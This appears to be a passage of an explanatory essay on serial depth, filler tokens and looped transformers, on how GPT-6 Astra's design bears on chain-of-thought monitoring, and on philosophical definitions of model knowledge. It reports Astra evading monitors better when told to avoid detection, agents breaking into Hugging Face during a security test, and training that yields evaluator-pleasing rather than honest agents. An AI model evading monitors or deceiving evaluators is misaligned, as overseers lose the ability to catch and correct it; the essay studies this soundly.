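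In these experiments, the models had to colour the points of a graph at random so that no two connected points had the same colour. The written chains covered the valid colourings fairly evenly, while the looped model kept producing the same few. Measuring serial depth would not reveal this difference.

### Filler tokens

A model can also get more computation from filler text, such as a row of dots between the question and the answer. The model computes a full set of hidden states at every dot, and the answer can draw on all of them. The dots add hardly any depth, because they are all the same and so carry no result from the top layer at one position to the bottom layer at the next. By Redwood Research's formula, the 60-layer model above has a depth of 4,740 with a text of 1,024 tokens. Doubling the length of the text with filler raises the depth only to 4,800.

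*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that transformers can match written reasoning on certain tasks by using filler tokens. It also explained that a transformer with any polynomial number of filler tokens can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class of problems solvable by constant-depth circuits, while written steps can let it solve problems outside that class.

*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that, without special training, models released before 2024 gained nothing from filler tokens, but filler raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on fairly easy competition mathematics from 45% to 51%. The model had to answer immediately both with and without filler.

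*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) studied what happens at the filler tokens in two large open models. One task was to recall two numbers and add them, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Another was to solve a chain of equations using only values given in the question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Model | No filler | With filler |
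|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a given number | DeepSeek V3 | 54 | 72 |
| Sum of two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21 | 24 |
| Sum of two facts | Kimi K2 | 27 | 36 |
| Chain of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31 | 61 |
| Chain of equations | Kimi K2 | 18 | 36 |

Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler, while scrambled numbers or letters helped less. Filler placed before the question did not help, because the model can't work on a question it hasn't read. For DeepSeek V3 on two facts, filler corrected about 9% of the answers, three times the small net gain, so it must also have made some correct answers wrong.

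Brauer and colleagues applied the output layer to the hidden states at the filler positions, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe did with Coconut's thoughts. In the two-fact problems, the first number usually appeared near the start of the filler and the second later. Their sum appeared in the upper layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 answered wrongly, both numbers still appeared but the sum did not. At that budget, the model had recalled both facts but failed to add them, which the wrong answer alone would not show.

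To test whether the model uses its states at the filler positions, Brauer and colleagues copied the stored attention vectors at those positions from one problem into another. The two problems added the same number to different facts. When the model solved the second problem with the copied vectors, the answer to the first rose from about 96th to 11th place among its predictions, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The filler states therefore influence the answer, although the model also relies on other information.

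The order of the intermediate results supports the theoretical limit. With filler, earlier values in the chain of equations appeared in lower layers and later values in higher ones, as they did without it. The filler mostly spread a single pass over more positions. When the model wrote out its steps, each value instead appeared just before the model wrote it down.

Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason, wrote its own filler in 71% of attempts after seeing examples and an instruction not to reason in words. On those attempts, counting raised its accuracy on the equations from 28.7% to 45.8%. This filler would count as much as any other text toward a limit on written tokens, but barely toward a limit on serial depth.

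### Tests without written reasoning

Researchers can measure what a model achieves without writing out its reasoning, instead of calculating how much hidden thinking its design allows. In *Think Fast* (June 2026), Gould, Ward and colleagues estimated time horizons for frontier models that have to answer without a chain of thought. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a person would need to do them. These horizons have been getting longer, according to Engels and colleagues' summary of the findings.

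Extra depth probably explains only part of this trend. Open models have become deeper slowly, and recent models benefit from filler while earlier ones did not, even though filler adds almost no depth. Newer models seem to have learned to do more with the depth they have.

Such a test comes closer than a depth figure to what people mean by knowledge, because it shows what a model worked out. But a low score doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability. Redwood Research notes that a model might be able to find an answer silently but not use its full ability when told to reply at once. Fine-tuning could bring the ability out, but a lot of fine-tuning might teach the model something new. A company can calculate the depth from the model's design, but it can't run the test until it has trained the model.

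### Serial depth as a budget

The budget b in the template can be expressed as serial depth for looped, continuous-thought and ordinary models. A 60-layer model that runs its layers twice and a 120-layer model of the same width both have a serial depth of 10,320. OpenAI has publicly made the same kind of comparison between the depths of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-4.

But models with equal depth can differ greatly in what they know. The 120-layer model has twice as many layers in which to store facts. The Mamba models that Yu and colleagues compared all applied 24 layers, but they also differed widely in accuracy on the hardest arithmetic expressions. Training determines what a model computes within the limit that depth sets on sequential computation.

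The count also treats every step alike, however little it contributes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, repeatedly rescales small tables of 16 numbers in each of its 61 layers. By Redwood Research's count, this adds 12,200 steps to the model's depth, although the operation has no learned weights and could hardly support hidden reasoning. Redwood Research calls this a flaw in its definition and suggests a better measure might give more weight to paths that do more computation.

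The longest path in a design may also be much longer than the model needs. In the full-bandwidth transformer, a hidden path can run through every token of a long reply. But on the texts that Wang, Cai and colleagues tried, three parallel passes reproduced almost all of the model's top choices, so a much shallower circuit can compute close to the same function, at least on those texts.

Depth doesn't measure how much a model computes in parallel, so filler can double a score without using up the depth budget. A group of models that exchanged hidden states would raise the same problem on a larger scale. Redwood Research suggests also tracking total computation in any system whose parts communicate without readable text.

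The readout adds serial steps of its own. A linear probe on a hidden state of 8,192 numbers adds about 14 by DeepMind's count, which is negligible beside a forward pass. Brauer and colleagues also used a much more powerful readout. The target value was among the top two decoded tokens in 35–85% of cases, depending on the task and model. When they gave the top 50 tokens to a separate language model to pick out the value, the best such model succeeded in 82–94% of cases. That judge runs through thousands of steps and could do some of the arithmetic itself, so Brauer and colleagues repeated the test with the true values removed from the list. They concluded that the judge had been choosing among values already there. Without such a check, counting only the first model's steps would mean crediting that model with any work the judge did.

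## GPT-6 Astra and the problem of an undisclosed budget

Outsiders could calculate the serial depth of Gemma 3 because Google publishes its design. OpenAI has not published the design of GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026 as its most capable broadly deployed model to date. Astra reportedly loops some of its layers. If it does, people outside OpenAI have to judge what it knows without knowing how much it computes before each token.

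### What OpenAI has disclosed

Two days before the release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved Astra but would make it reveal less of its thinking. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) recounts that an anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development" said the technique was recurrent depth. "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in hidden states that people can't read.

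OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on X within hours. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* reproduces his post. He wrote that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He added that OpenAI cares deeply about monitoring chains of thought, and that monitoring them is becoming harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

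Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrent depth. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it back to the post. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, reported that Pachocki had promised more details about the architecture, but the post promises only an explanation of why monitoring is getting harder. Almost a week after the release, Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, still referred to "architecture rumors".

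OpenAI's later publications have added little. The data and training section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning and long chains of thought, but doesn't give the number of layers or loops. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the seven safety highlights OpenAI released with GPT-6.2 Astra in November, none of which concerns architecture.

The closest thing to a statement on architecture is *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published on 10 November by Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers (2026). They found that "some architectural changes" improve a model's ability to reason without written steps. In their summary, they do not identify the changes or say whether Astra has them.

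### What a factor of two leaves open

OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth either, so Pachocki's comparison relates one unknown number to another. Suppose GPT-4 had 120 layers. Astra could then apply between 60 and 240. If it applied 120, it could have 120 separate layers, 60 that run twice or 30 that run four times. The Ouro and Mamba experiments showed that such models can differ greatly in how many facts they store and how well they calculate. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra has three or four loops, but it assumes that a looped model would probably be somewhat shallower than GPT-4.

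Doubling a model's depth may also matter more than it sounds. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate that a model with 1.3 times as many layers can complete tasks twice as long without written reasoning. By that estimate, doubling the layers would make the tasks about six times as long. The estimate comes from open models that also differ in ways other than depth, and extra loops probably help less than extra layers. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute nevertheless draws a similar lesson from experts on circuit complexity, who told him that a limit on depth achieves little unless it is very low.

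Ryan Greenblatt, who led Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, objected that Pachocki's statement would still be true if Astra had a "dial" for its depth that OpenAI had set low but could easily turn up, perhaps after a little fine-tuning. An ordinary transformer has no such setting.

Open models give mixed evidence about the effect of adding loops. Huginn works at many depths, while Ouro gets worse beyond the four loops it was trained with. Raschka reports that the developers of Nanbeige 4.2, a small Chinese model that runs its 22 layers twice, found that further passes brought hardly any benefit and made training much slower. Loopie, which *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* describes as the largest looped model in the published literature, also uses only two loops. These results make a jump to hundreds of loops less likely, but they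 come from models far smaller than Astra.

### Written reasoning that tells monitors less

OpenAI tests how well a monitor, usually another AI model, can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also has more control over what it writes there. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’*, the system card describes the decrease in monitorability as "substantial".

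The most worrying results come from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection. Across OpenAI's alignment tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside text that seems to be about something else. OpenAI infers that the risk of undetected misbehaviour may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

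How reassuring this is depends on how much Astra can work out without writing. A task that needs a long written chain of reasoning in one model may need none in a deeper one. The range of tasks that OpenAI's reassurance covers can therefore change with the architecture or the training, and outsiders can't determine that range from the published depth.

The decline continued with the next version. OpenAI says, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that GPT-6.2 Astra evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. Monitors that see the model's actions as well as its reasoning can still catch particular attempts at sabotage. OpenAI had said in September that it would not accept further degradation "beyond a limit" but, as Gizmodo points out, did not define the limit.

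### Capability, depth or both

OpenAI's researchers attribute the decline mainly to greater capability and to the way they now train and use models. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay published three days after the release, gives several causes. Models now communicate with people, other AI systems and software tools while they reason. OpenAI has to supervise many of those exchanges, which blurs its rule against supervising the reasoning. The rule matters because a model has no direct incentive to hide anything in its chain of thought if that text is never judged in training. Models have also become better at reasoning about and manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining has made them much smarter when they don't write any reasoning.

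Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, likewise blamed rising intelligence rather than changes in architecture. He was a lead author of the 2025 paper in favor of preserving readable reasoning, and Pachocki was a co-author.

Greater depth is a plausible contributor, given Redwood Research's work. Redwood uses opaque serial depth as a proxy for how much a model can reason without writing, and considers this highly relevant to monitoring. If Astra is deeper than Sol, it should need to write down less. But OpenAI has compared Astra's depth with GPT-4's, not Sol's, so its figure doesn't show whether Astra is deeper than Sol, the model it compared Astra with on monitorability.

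Capability and depth partly overlap as explanations. Looping can improve a model's predictions in pretraining, so it may be one source of the silent intelligence that Pachocki describes. The November paper by Pachocki and his co-authors lists better pretraining and some architectural changes as causes of stronger reasoning without written steps. It attributes greater control over the chain of thought to reinforcement learning and to training on model-written text. Depth is therefore more likely to explain what Astra can do silently than to explain its control over what it writes.

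Raschka warns against connecting looping with hidden reasoning at all. He writes that reusing layers "does not by itself suppress visible chain of thought", because it only adds computation before the next token, as ordinary layers do. A model with more loops may need fewer written steps, but so may a larger model without loops. 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, a Chinese edition of his longer article, summarizes his explanation that chains of thought are shorter because stronger models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. GPT-5.6 Luna, which is smaller than Sol, uses 80% more tokens to reach similar performance, yet nobody concludes from this that Sol is harder to interpret.

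Raschka is right that a short chain of thought is not evidence of looping. But fewer mistakes would not explain why Astra has more control over its chain of thought, or why it does better when OpenAI tells it to avoid detection. The comparison with larger models also suggests that any increase in silent computation, whether from size or from loops, could make monitoring harder.

OpenAI could separate the causes with a controlled experiment: train two models on the same data, one with loops and one without, bring them to similar overall ability, and compare how much a monitor can learn from their written reasoning. Without such results for Astra, the public evidence shows that monitoring became harder but not how much looping contributed.

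### The dispute over precedent

Many critics worried less about Astra than about what other companies would do next. Several safety experts told Kahn that OpenAI's example could make looping normal, and that competitors would extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Hashim reports that some critics thought no company should risk weakening monitoring to improve performance. Before Pachocki replied, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines.

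In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test, and outside investigators reconstructed the attack largely from chains of thought. Greenblatt said that losing these records "would have greatly undermined our investigation", according to Gizmodo.

OpenAI replied that it had limited its use of the technique to keep Astra's reasoning readable. Pachocki responded to the argument about precedent by warning that "confused reporting" could itself start a race, presumably because rivals would believe that OpenAI had already abandoned readable reasoning. OpenAI's reply addresses the charge that Astra reasons mostly in hidden states, but not the worry about precedent, because a company that adds loops can always describe the next increase as limited too. A commitment to a maximum depth would address that worry better, if outsiders could check the figure.

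### An answer without a budget

Suppose someone asks Astra for the product of two large numbers, tells it to answer at once and gets the right result. To fill in the template "Astra knows the product at budget b", the user needs a value for b. The user can report that the model wrote no reasoning, but not how many times its layers ran. If GPT-6.2 Astra then gets a harder product right that GPT-6 Astra got wrong, it may have learned more, or OpenAI may have raised the number of loops. Ouro's scores on competition problems showed that one extra loop can raise results enough to look like a new generation of model.

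The written part of the budget is also only partly visible. OpenAI designed o1-preview, its first reasoning model, to hide the chain of thought from users. Pachocki explains that this was mainly to protect the chain of thought from pressure to make it look good. Outsiders can compare how many tokens two models use, as with Luna and Sol, but not how much computation went into each token.

A correct answer shows that the deployed system can produce it with whatever computation OpenAI allows, but a wrong answer is much harder to interpret because the same weights might succeed at another compute setting.

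Several disclosures would help. On September 10, 2026, Redwood Research asked AI companies for some of them in its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability*.

| Disclosure | What outsiders could then state | In Redwood Research's proposal? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum depth | An upper limit on the hidden steps behind each token | Yes, the largest depth among a company's advanced models in significant use |
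| Typical depth | The usual budget for a token | Yes, for representative, widely used models |
| Whether depth varies by input, and the depth used for each answer | The budget for a particular answer | No |
| Access to intermediate states | Whether the answer was available earlier | No |

The "typical" depth in the proposal is typical across a company's models, not across the questions put to one model. This suits the proposal's purpose of tracking whether the industry is moving towards hidden reasoning. A typical depth would also be enough to state the budget per token for a model with a fixed number of loops, but not for one with a learned halting rule.

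The proposal covers every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including unreleased research prototypes. Companies would publish their method of calculation and apply it to open models, which would give outsiders a known reference point that GPT-4 does not provide. To protect trade secrets, outside evaluators could check the figures by interviewing employees without seeing the architecture. Employees would also have a way to report false claims.

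Redwood Research suggests another measure that doesn't require a depth figure. A company could test how much a design change improves a model's answers without written reasoning, compared with how much it improves the model overall. An unusually large gain without written reasoning would suggest that the model was doing more of its thinking out of sight. The test would show a change in what the model can do without writing out its reasoning, but not how many steps it takes.

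Even a verified depth figure applies to only one configuration. In its November paper, Redwood Research calculates depth from the design, the training method and the settings a company intends to use in deployment. A company that later raised the number of loops would need to report a new figure. Redwood Research also asks companies to say whether they train shallow models on the outputs of deep ones, since a shallow model might learn skills this way that it could not have developed alone. The shallow model could then produce in a single pass an answer that the deep model needed many loops to reach.

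To build an answer profile, outsiders would need depth figures and either the model's prediction after each loop or the hidden states from which to decode it, as Olszowiec and colleagues had for Ouro and Huginn. Pachocki wants OpenAI to train monitors with direct access to a network's internals, but that would serve the company's own oversight. Redwood Research's proposal would let outside experts run their own experiments on monitorability, but it does not specifically require access to hidden states. An evaluator who knew that Astra had used four loops but could see only the final text would not know whether the model had already reached its answer after one.

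## Ways of defining knowledge when thinking time varies inside the model

If OpenAI published Astra's design, the number of loops behind each token, and the prediction after each loop, outsiders could draw up a complete answer profile. They would still have to decide which parts of it show that the model knows something. At least five definitions of knowledge are available, and they can give different results for the same model and question.

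### An invented model and five verdicts

The model in this example is invented. It loops a block of 10 layers, has a learned halting rule, and must give the product 17 × 23, which is 391, as its next token. The halting rule stops the model after 8 iterations, but an experimenter can override the rule and has tried six settings. The experimenter has also trained a linear probe on other multiplication problems to rank possible answers from the model's final state.

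| Iterations | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers applied | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
| Model's answer | 371 | 381 | 391 | 391 | 401 | 401 |
| Probe's top answer | 371 | 391 | 391 | 391 | 391 | 401 |

| Definition | The model knows the answer if it gives it … | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Passes or tokens | in one forward pass, or within n written tokens | Yes at 4 or 8 iterations, no at the other settings, and all six are single passes |
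| 2. Fixed computation | within a set serial depth or amount of computation | No with a limit of 20 layers, yes with 80; with 320, no if only the last answer counts and yes if an earlier one is enough |
| 3. Own stopping point | when its own halting rule stops it | Yes, at 8 iterations |
| 4. Limit | from some point on, however long it continues | Apparently no, though 32 iterations cannot settle it |
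| 5. Answer profile | (no single verdict) | Output right at 4 and 8 iterations, probe right from 2 to 16 |

### Counting passes or tokens

Anyone who can query a model can count the tokens it writes, without access to its internals. For a standard transformer, a definition based on this count is also precise, because each token passes through the stack of layers once.

That definition is no longer precise when a model loops. All six runs of the invented model are single passes that end in one token, so the definition applies to each of them, yet it implies that the model knows the answer in some runs and doesn't in others. The same problem arises in practice with Huginn, and Coconut's passes that output no token make a token count unreliable too.

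Specifying how many iterations a pass contains turns the definition into a limit on computation. Counting only the pass that the model performs when nobody interferes turns it into a definition based on where the model stops iterating. In both cases, the added condition determines whether the model counts as knowing something.

### A fixed amount of computation

A limit on serial depth removes this ambiguity and allows comparisons between different designs. Logicians reached a similar idea through different reasoning. In standard epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, an agent knows a statement if it is true in every situation that fits the agent's information. Since 17 × 23 is 391 in every possible situation, the theory implies that everyone knows this product, along with every other logical and mathematical truth. Logicians call this the problem of logical omniscience.

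Duc, in *Reasoning about Rational, but not Logically Omniscient Agents* (1997), proposed describing what an agent can come to know by reasoning. If B follows from A, his logic does not imply that an agent who knows A also knows B. It implies something weaker:

K A → ⟨F⟩ K B

Here K means "the agent knows that" and ⟨F⟩ means "after some course of thought". Someone who knows the multiplication table and the rules for carrying may not know the product yet, but can work it out. Bjerring and Skipper's *A Dynamic Solution to the Problem of Logical Omniscience* (2019) goes further and counts the reasoning steps an agent needs to get from its present beliefs to a conclusion.

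Duc's later paper *Why explicit knowledge is not enough* (2001) specifies the amount of time. An agent knows something within n units of time if, when asked, it can reliably derive the answer in that time. When n is 0, the agent already knows the answer. This definition suits situations with a deadline. Duc mentions chess, where a player's choice depends on what they can work out before the next move is due.

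The word "reliably" helps with the awkward verdict at 320 layers. Duc compares an agent who happens to pick a fast procedure from many to a shooter who once hits a target a kilometre away by accident. The hit shows that success was possible, but nobody could count on the shooter to repeat it. Similarly, the invented model passes through 391 on its way to 32 iterations, but that alone doesn't show that it can reliably give the answer. It can do so within 320 layers if its halting rule regularly stops it on the right product, which takes only 80 layers, but not if an operator disables the rule and takes the last answer.

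It is still hard to choose the depth limit. Nothing about the multiplication problem favours 80 layers over 20 or 320. A deadline can set the limit for a chess program, and a comparison with a well-known model can set it for a safety report, but both come from outside the model being tested. A failure at a given depth also doesn't show that the depth was too small, since the model may have learned not to use it, as one of Huginn's failed predecessors did.

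### The model's own stopping point

A halting rule makes an outside number unnecessary. The closest match in the older theory is algorithmic knowledge, which Halpern, Moses and Vardi, in *Algorithmic Knowledge* (1994), defined by a procedure that forms part of the agent. The agent's state contains some data ℓ and an algorithm A. Given a statement φ, the algorithm returns "Yes", "No" or "?", and the agent knows φ if

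A(φ, ℓ) = "Yes"

"No" means that the agent does not know that φ is true, while "?" means that it can't work out whether it knows φ. Under this definition, an expert blackjack player can know more than a novice with the same information, because the expert uses a better algorithm.

Halpern and colleagues require the agent's state to include the algorithm it will use, because the existence of a suitable algorithm is not enough. In their example, one procedure always answers "Yes" and another always answers "No". When asked whether the agent knows a particular statement, one of the two must give the right reply, and anyone could run both. But this is useless to someone who can't tell which one to trust.

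The six settings of the invented model raise the same problem. Two of them give the right product, and the halting rule selects one of these. Huginn has no halting unit, so its operator often supplies this part of the algorithm by choosing the number of iterations. It would then be more accurate to attribute knowledge of the answer to the model and its operator's settings together.

The definition does not guarantee that what an agent "knows" is true. Halpern and colleagues accept that, as it stands, it describes a kind of belief. It describes knowledge only if the algorithm is sound, meaning its "Yes" and "No" answers are always correct. An algorithm that always returned "?" would be sound but useless. Most halting rules have no "?" option. They determine when the model stops, and the model then gives an answer whether or not it has found a good one. Popescu and colleagues' gate, for example,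 often stopped on wrong answers.

A more serious objection is that the stopping point can change while the model's stored facts and skills stay the same. If someone raised the invented model's halting threshold until it ran for 16 iterations, it would no longer know the product by this definition, even though its weights had not changed. The definition therefore describes a deployed system, with all its settings, much better than a set of weights.

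Algorithmic knowledge allows more than one verdict per run. Halpern and colleagues divide time into rounds and require the algorithm to finish within a round, but they let whoever uses the theory choose the length of a round, and therefore how much computation is allowed. If the whole run up to the halt is one round, the invented model knows the product, but if each iteration is a round, it knows the product at some iterations and not at others. Halpern and Pucella show in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (2007) that the basic definition excludes little. Without restrictions on the algorithm, it can describe an agent that knows any finite list of statements and nothing else.

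### The limit of further iteration

Another way to avoid an arbitrary number is to define what the model knows as the answer it would give if it never stopped iterating. When the hidden state reaches a fixed point, that answer doesn't depend on a halting threshold or a time penalty. If the model is also path independent, as Huginn's training encourages it to be, the answer doesn't depend on the random starting state either. It then depends only on the weights and the input, which is what one might want from a claim about the model itself.

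Duc's ⟨F⟩ K B requires less than this, since the agent has to know B only at some later moment. To ensure that knowledge lasts, he adds an axiom:

K A → [F] K A

[F] means "after any course of thought", so under the axiom an agent never loses knowledge by thinking. This matters because reasoning builds on earlier results. An agent that forgot A as soon as it had used A to derive B could not then conclude "A and B". Duc limits the axiom to statements whose truth does not change over time or through the agent's own reasoning.

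The statement that 17 × 23 is 391 meets this condition, but the invented model stops getting it right somewhere between 8 and 16 iterations. TRM also solved some Sudoku boards and then lost the solutions, and the Ouro models lose many correct answers beyond four loops. Such networks can be right after some amount of thought without being right however long they think. Duc noted in 1997 that his agents' knowledge only grows, and he left a logic for agents that revise what they know as an open problem.

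The limit may not exist, and even if it does, no experiment can reach it. Some of Huginn's states orbit or drift instead of settling, and even the invented model might return to 391 after a thousand iterations. Halpern and colleagues avoid this problem by excluding algorithms that never finish.

Even when there is a limit, using it to define knowledge can overstate what a model knows. Halpern and colleagues give the example of someone who intercepts an encrypted message without the secret key. That person has all the information needed to recover the text, but would need a huge amount of computing power to do it. They call this implicit knowledge and say it would probably be of no practical use. Under the limit definition, a network that would decode the message after a billion iterations already knows its contents.

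### A separate verdict for each condition

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz says that a chess player who fails to see that a move allows an easy checkmate isn't ignorant, but has all the information and can't access it in time. If a model's access to an answer also varies with thinking time, it may be better to record when the model has access than to give a single verdict on whether it knows the answer.

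*Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) develops this idea with the example of Jack, whose neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. When asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, Jack replies at once that she is the person in 23-H, but he can't produce her name when asked who lives in 23-H. If we say simply that he knows or doesn't know who lives there, we wrongly predict one of his two responses. Elga and Rayo instead draw up an access table, which lists the information available to Jack under each condition.

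An answer profile is much like an access table whose conditions are budgets and readouts. This extends the idea of an access table beyond its original examples, which mostly vary the question or the task and concern information that is available immediately. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* treats fragmentation and representation processing as distinct approaches to limited access. Both apply to a looped model, because its answer can depend on the wording of the question and on the number of times it processes its state.

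Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, argue that a single state of belief can't describe a competent but limited reasoner. Let q(A) be the reasoner's confidence in A. If A obviously implies B, a competent reasoner should be at least as confident of B as of A. A long calculation is a chain of obvious steps from A₁ to Aₙ, so

q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ)

If a chain of obvious steps leads from the rules of arithmetic (A₁) to a product (Aₙ), anyone who is confident of the rules and respects every step must be at least as confident of the product. A single set of confidence levels must therefore either violate a step or already include the result. Someone with several sets, each for a different condition, can accept every step while attending to it and still not have the result.

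Elga and Rayo acknowledge an alternative from Skipper and Bjerring, which gives the agent a single state at each moment and limits how that state may change as the agent reasons. A looped model fits this description well, since each iteration replaces its state. In practice, both approaches require a claim about what the model knows to specify either the condition or the moment.

Elga and Rayo reject turning the table back into a yes or a no by saying that an agent believes whatever at least one row contains. Under that rule, a looped model would count as knowing an answer if it was correct at any iteration, even by a lucky guess. They instead ask whether the table as a whole predicts enough of the behaviour that people ordinarily associate with the belief, and they admit that no simple principle captures this. By that standard, it would be reasonable to say that the invented model knows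 the product if it normally runs for 4 to 8 iterations, but misleading to say so if it normally runs for 32.

One objection to an answer profile is that it may merely list what the model did. Six iteration counts, two readouts and ten wordings of a question already give 120 entries. Elga and Rayo face the same objection, and reply that the conditions should be fine enough to capture the behaviour but coarse enough to reveal a pattern. For the invented model's own output, three conditions are enough: fewer than 4 iterations, 4 to 8, and more than 8. Profiles over many questions can also explain a model's behaviour. Massoli and colleagues found that models with more people to remember needed more loops to recall them, which no single verdict would have shown.

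### Beliefs ascribed to a computation

A profile includes every readout, so it needs some rule about which readouts are fair. Christiano considered this question in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), two years before he and his colleagues described the SmartVault. He wanted to define a question-answering system that is better informed than any simpler computation, so he first had to explain what it means for an arbitrary computation C to believe something.

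Christiano describes three ways to define what C knows and doesn't choose between them. We can give C encoded questions and treat its answers as its beliefs. We can assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer what it must believe for its move to make sense. Or we can examine how C's output depends on the facts. If C returns 1 for the number 113327, and would have returned 0 if that number had been composite, then C "knows" that 113327 is prime. Christiano concedes that this third method is imprecise, since it depends on what would have happened if a mathematical fact had been different.

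With a neural network, an experimenter can get some of the same evidence by changing the question. If the invented model also gives 408 for 17 × 24 and 414 for 18 × 23 at 4 iterations, its answer of 391 is unlikely to be luck.

These methods apply to parts of a computation as well as to the whole. The first four iterations of the invented model are part of its 32-iteration run, so 391 is among the beliefs we could ascribe to that run, even though it ends at 401. The main restriction is that the method for ascribing beliefs must not do the "hard work" itself, which rules out a probe that multiplies. Christiano calls this the least formal point in his account.

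Computation limits enter his theory through the overseer. He writes A[C] for a question-answering system that can use more resources when C is more complex. The system is universal if, for every C, its answers dominate all the beliefs that anyone could reasonably ascribe to C. The condition for dominance is

E[X | Φ(E¹, E²)] = E[E¹[X] | Φ(E¹, E²)]

E stands for a judge's expectations, E¹ for the overseer's and E² for those ascribed to C. X is any bounded quantity, and Φ is any simple piece of information about the overseer's and C's expectations. In words, a judge who learns what the overseer and C both expect should adopt the overseer's expectations. If the overseer gives an event a probability of 70% and C gives it 20%, the judge should give it 70%.

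An overseer that met this standard would not need to know which iteration of a looped model held its "real" belief, because it would do at least as well as all of them. But the standard is very demanding, and it depends on whose expectations E represents. It also does not define knowledge. Christiano writes that he has "no idea how to define knowledge or justified belief" and therefore works only with beliefs.

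### Belief without a computation limit

Friedl and colleagues need a notion of belief for their 2026 impossibility result, and they choose one without a budget. They represent an agent's beliefs as a causal model, a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each effect given its causes. An answer y to a question about a variable Y is honest if the agent considers no other value more probable:

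Pr(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | observations) for every other value y′

The probabilities come from the agent's own causal model, which may be mistaken. In one example, a system receives readings of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and has to report whether the sun was shining. Its honest answer is its best guess from those readings.

Friedl and colleagues mention in a footnote that an agent with more computing power might draw better conclusions from the same causal model, but they assume that every agent makes optimal use of its model. Neither their definition of belief nor their theorem includes a limit on computation.

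Under this assumption, an honest agent can be wrong for only two reasons, which Friedl and colleagues illustrate with football referees. One referee lacks the information to make the right call because his linesman made a mistake. Another has perfect linesmen but believes that someone has bribed them, so his causal model is wrong. The invented model at 2 iterations matches neither referee. It has the numbers and presumably the method, since it multiplies correctly at 4 iterations, but it has not finished calculating. If we credit it with a causal model that includes arithmetic, optimal use of that causal model yields 391, so its answer of 381 counts as dishonest. To treat 381 as an honest mistake, we would have to attribute a different set of beliefs to it at each number of iterations.

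The theorem applies when an evaluator judges every answer correctly during training but would make mistakes in some other situation, and the training method does not favor any one agent among those that perform equally well on the training cases. Training may then produce an agent that predicts the evaluator's verdict, like the human simulator in the SmartVault example, instead of one that reports its beliefs. This result is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it shows that such training cannot guarantee honesty without showing that honest agents are impossible. Friedl and colleagues suggest that feedback from a model's internals might help.

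A computation limit would probably not remove the problem, which arises because two different agents can give the same answers throughout training. But it would raise the question of whether an honest model should report its best guess when it stops or the better one it could reach with more time. The theorem does not address this question.

### The computation used before acting

The relevant computation budget depends on why someone is asking what the model knows. To explain an action, the budget is the computation the model used before it acted, because nothing it worked out afterwards could have guided the action.

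The older theories support this choice. Halpern and colleagues developed algorithmic knowledge because agents can act only on what they explicitly know. In Elga and Rayo's decision theory, an agent acts on the row of the access table that applies at that moment. Soysal's *An Algorithmic Impossible-Worlds Model of Belief and Knowledge* (2023) includes the link to action in its definition of belief. An agent believes a claim if it can easily compute that the claim is true, and so can make its actions depend on it.

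Suppose the invented model must pay for 17 chairs at £23 each. Without outside limits, it runs for 8 iterations and pays £391, so the correct product guided the payment. If an operator limits it to 2 iterations, it pays £381. It would have found 391 two iterations later, but that doesn't explain the payment it made. When the model stops itself, this approach agrees with the stopping-point definition. The approach also covers Huginn, where someone else may choose the number of iterations, and would cover Astra if OpenAI disclosed how much computation preceded an action.

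Ouro's released code runs loops after the exit that do not contribute to the token chosen there, so the budget for that token excludes them. But if later tokens can attend to the results of such loops, as in Wu and colleagues' models, the loops count toward the budget for any later action. If the model wrote a thousand tokens before it acted, the budget includes both the text and the hidden computation behind every token.

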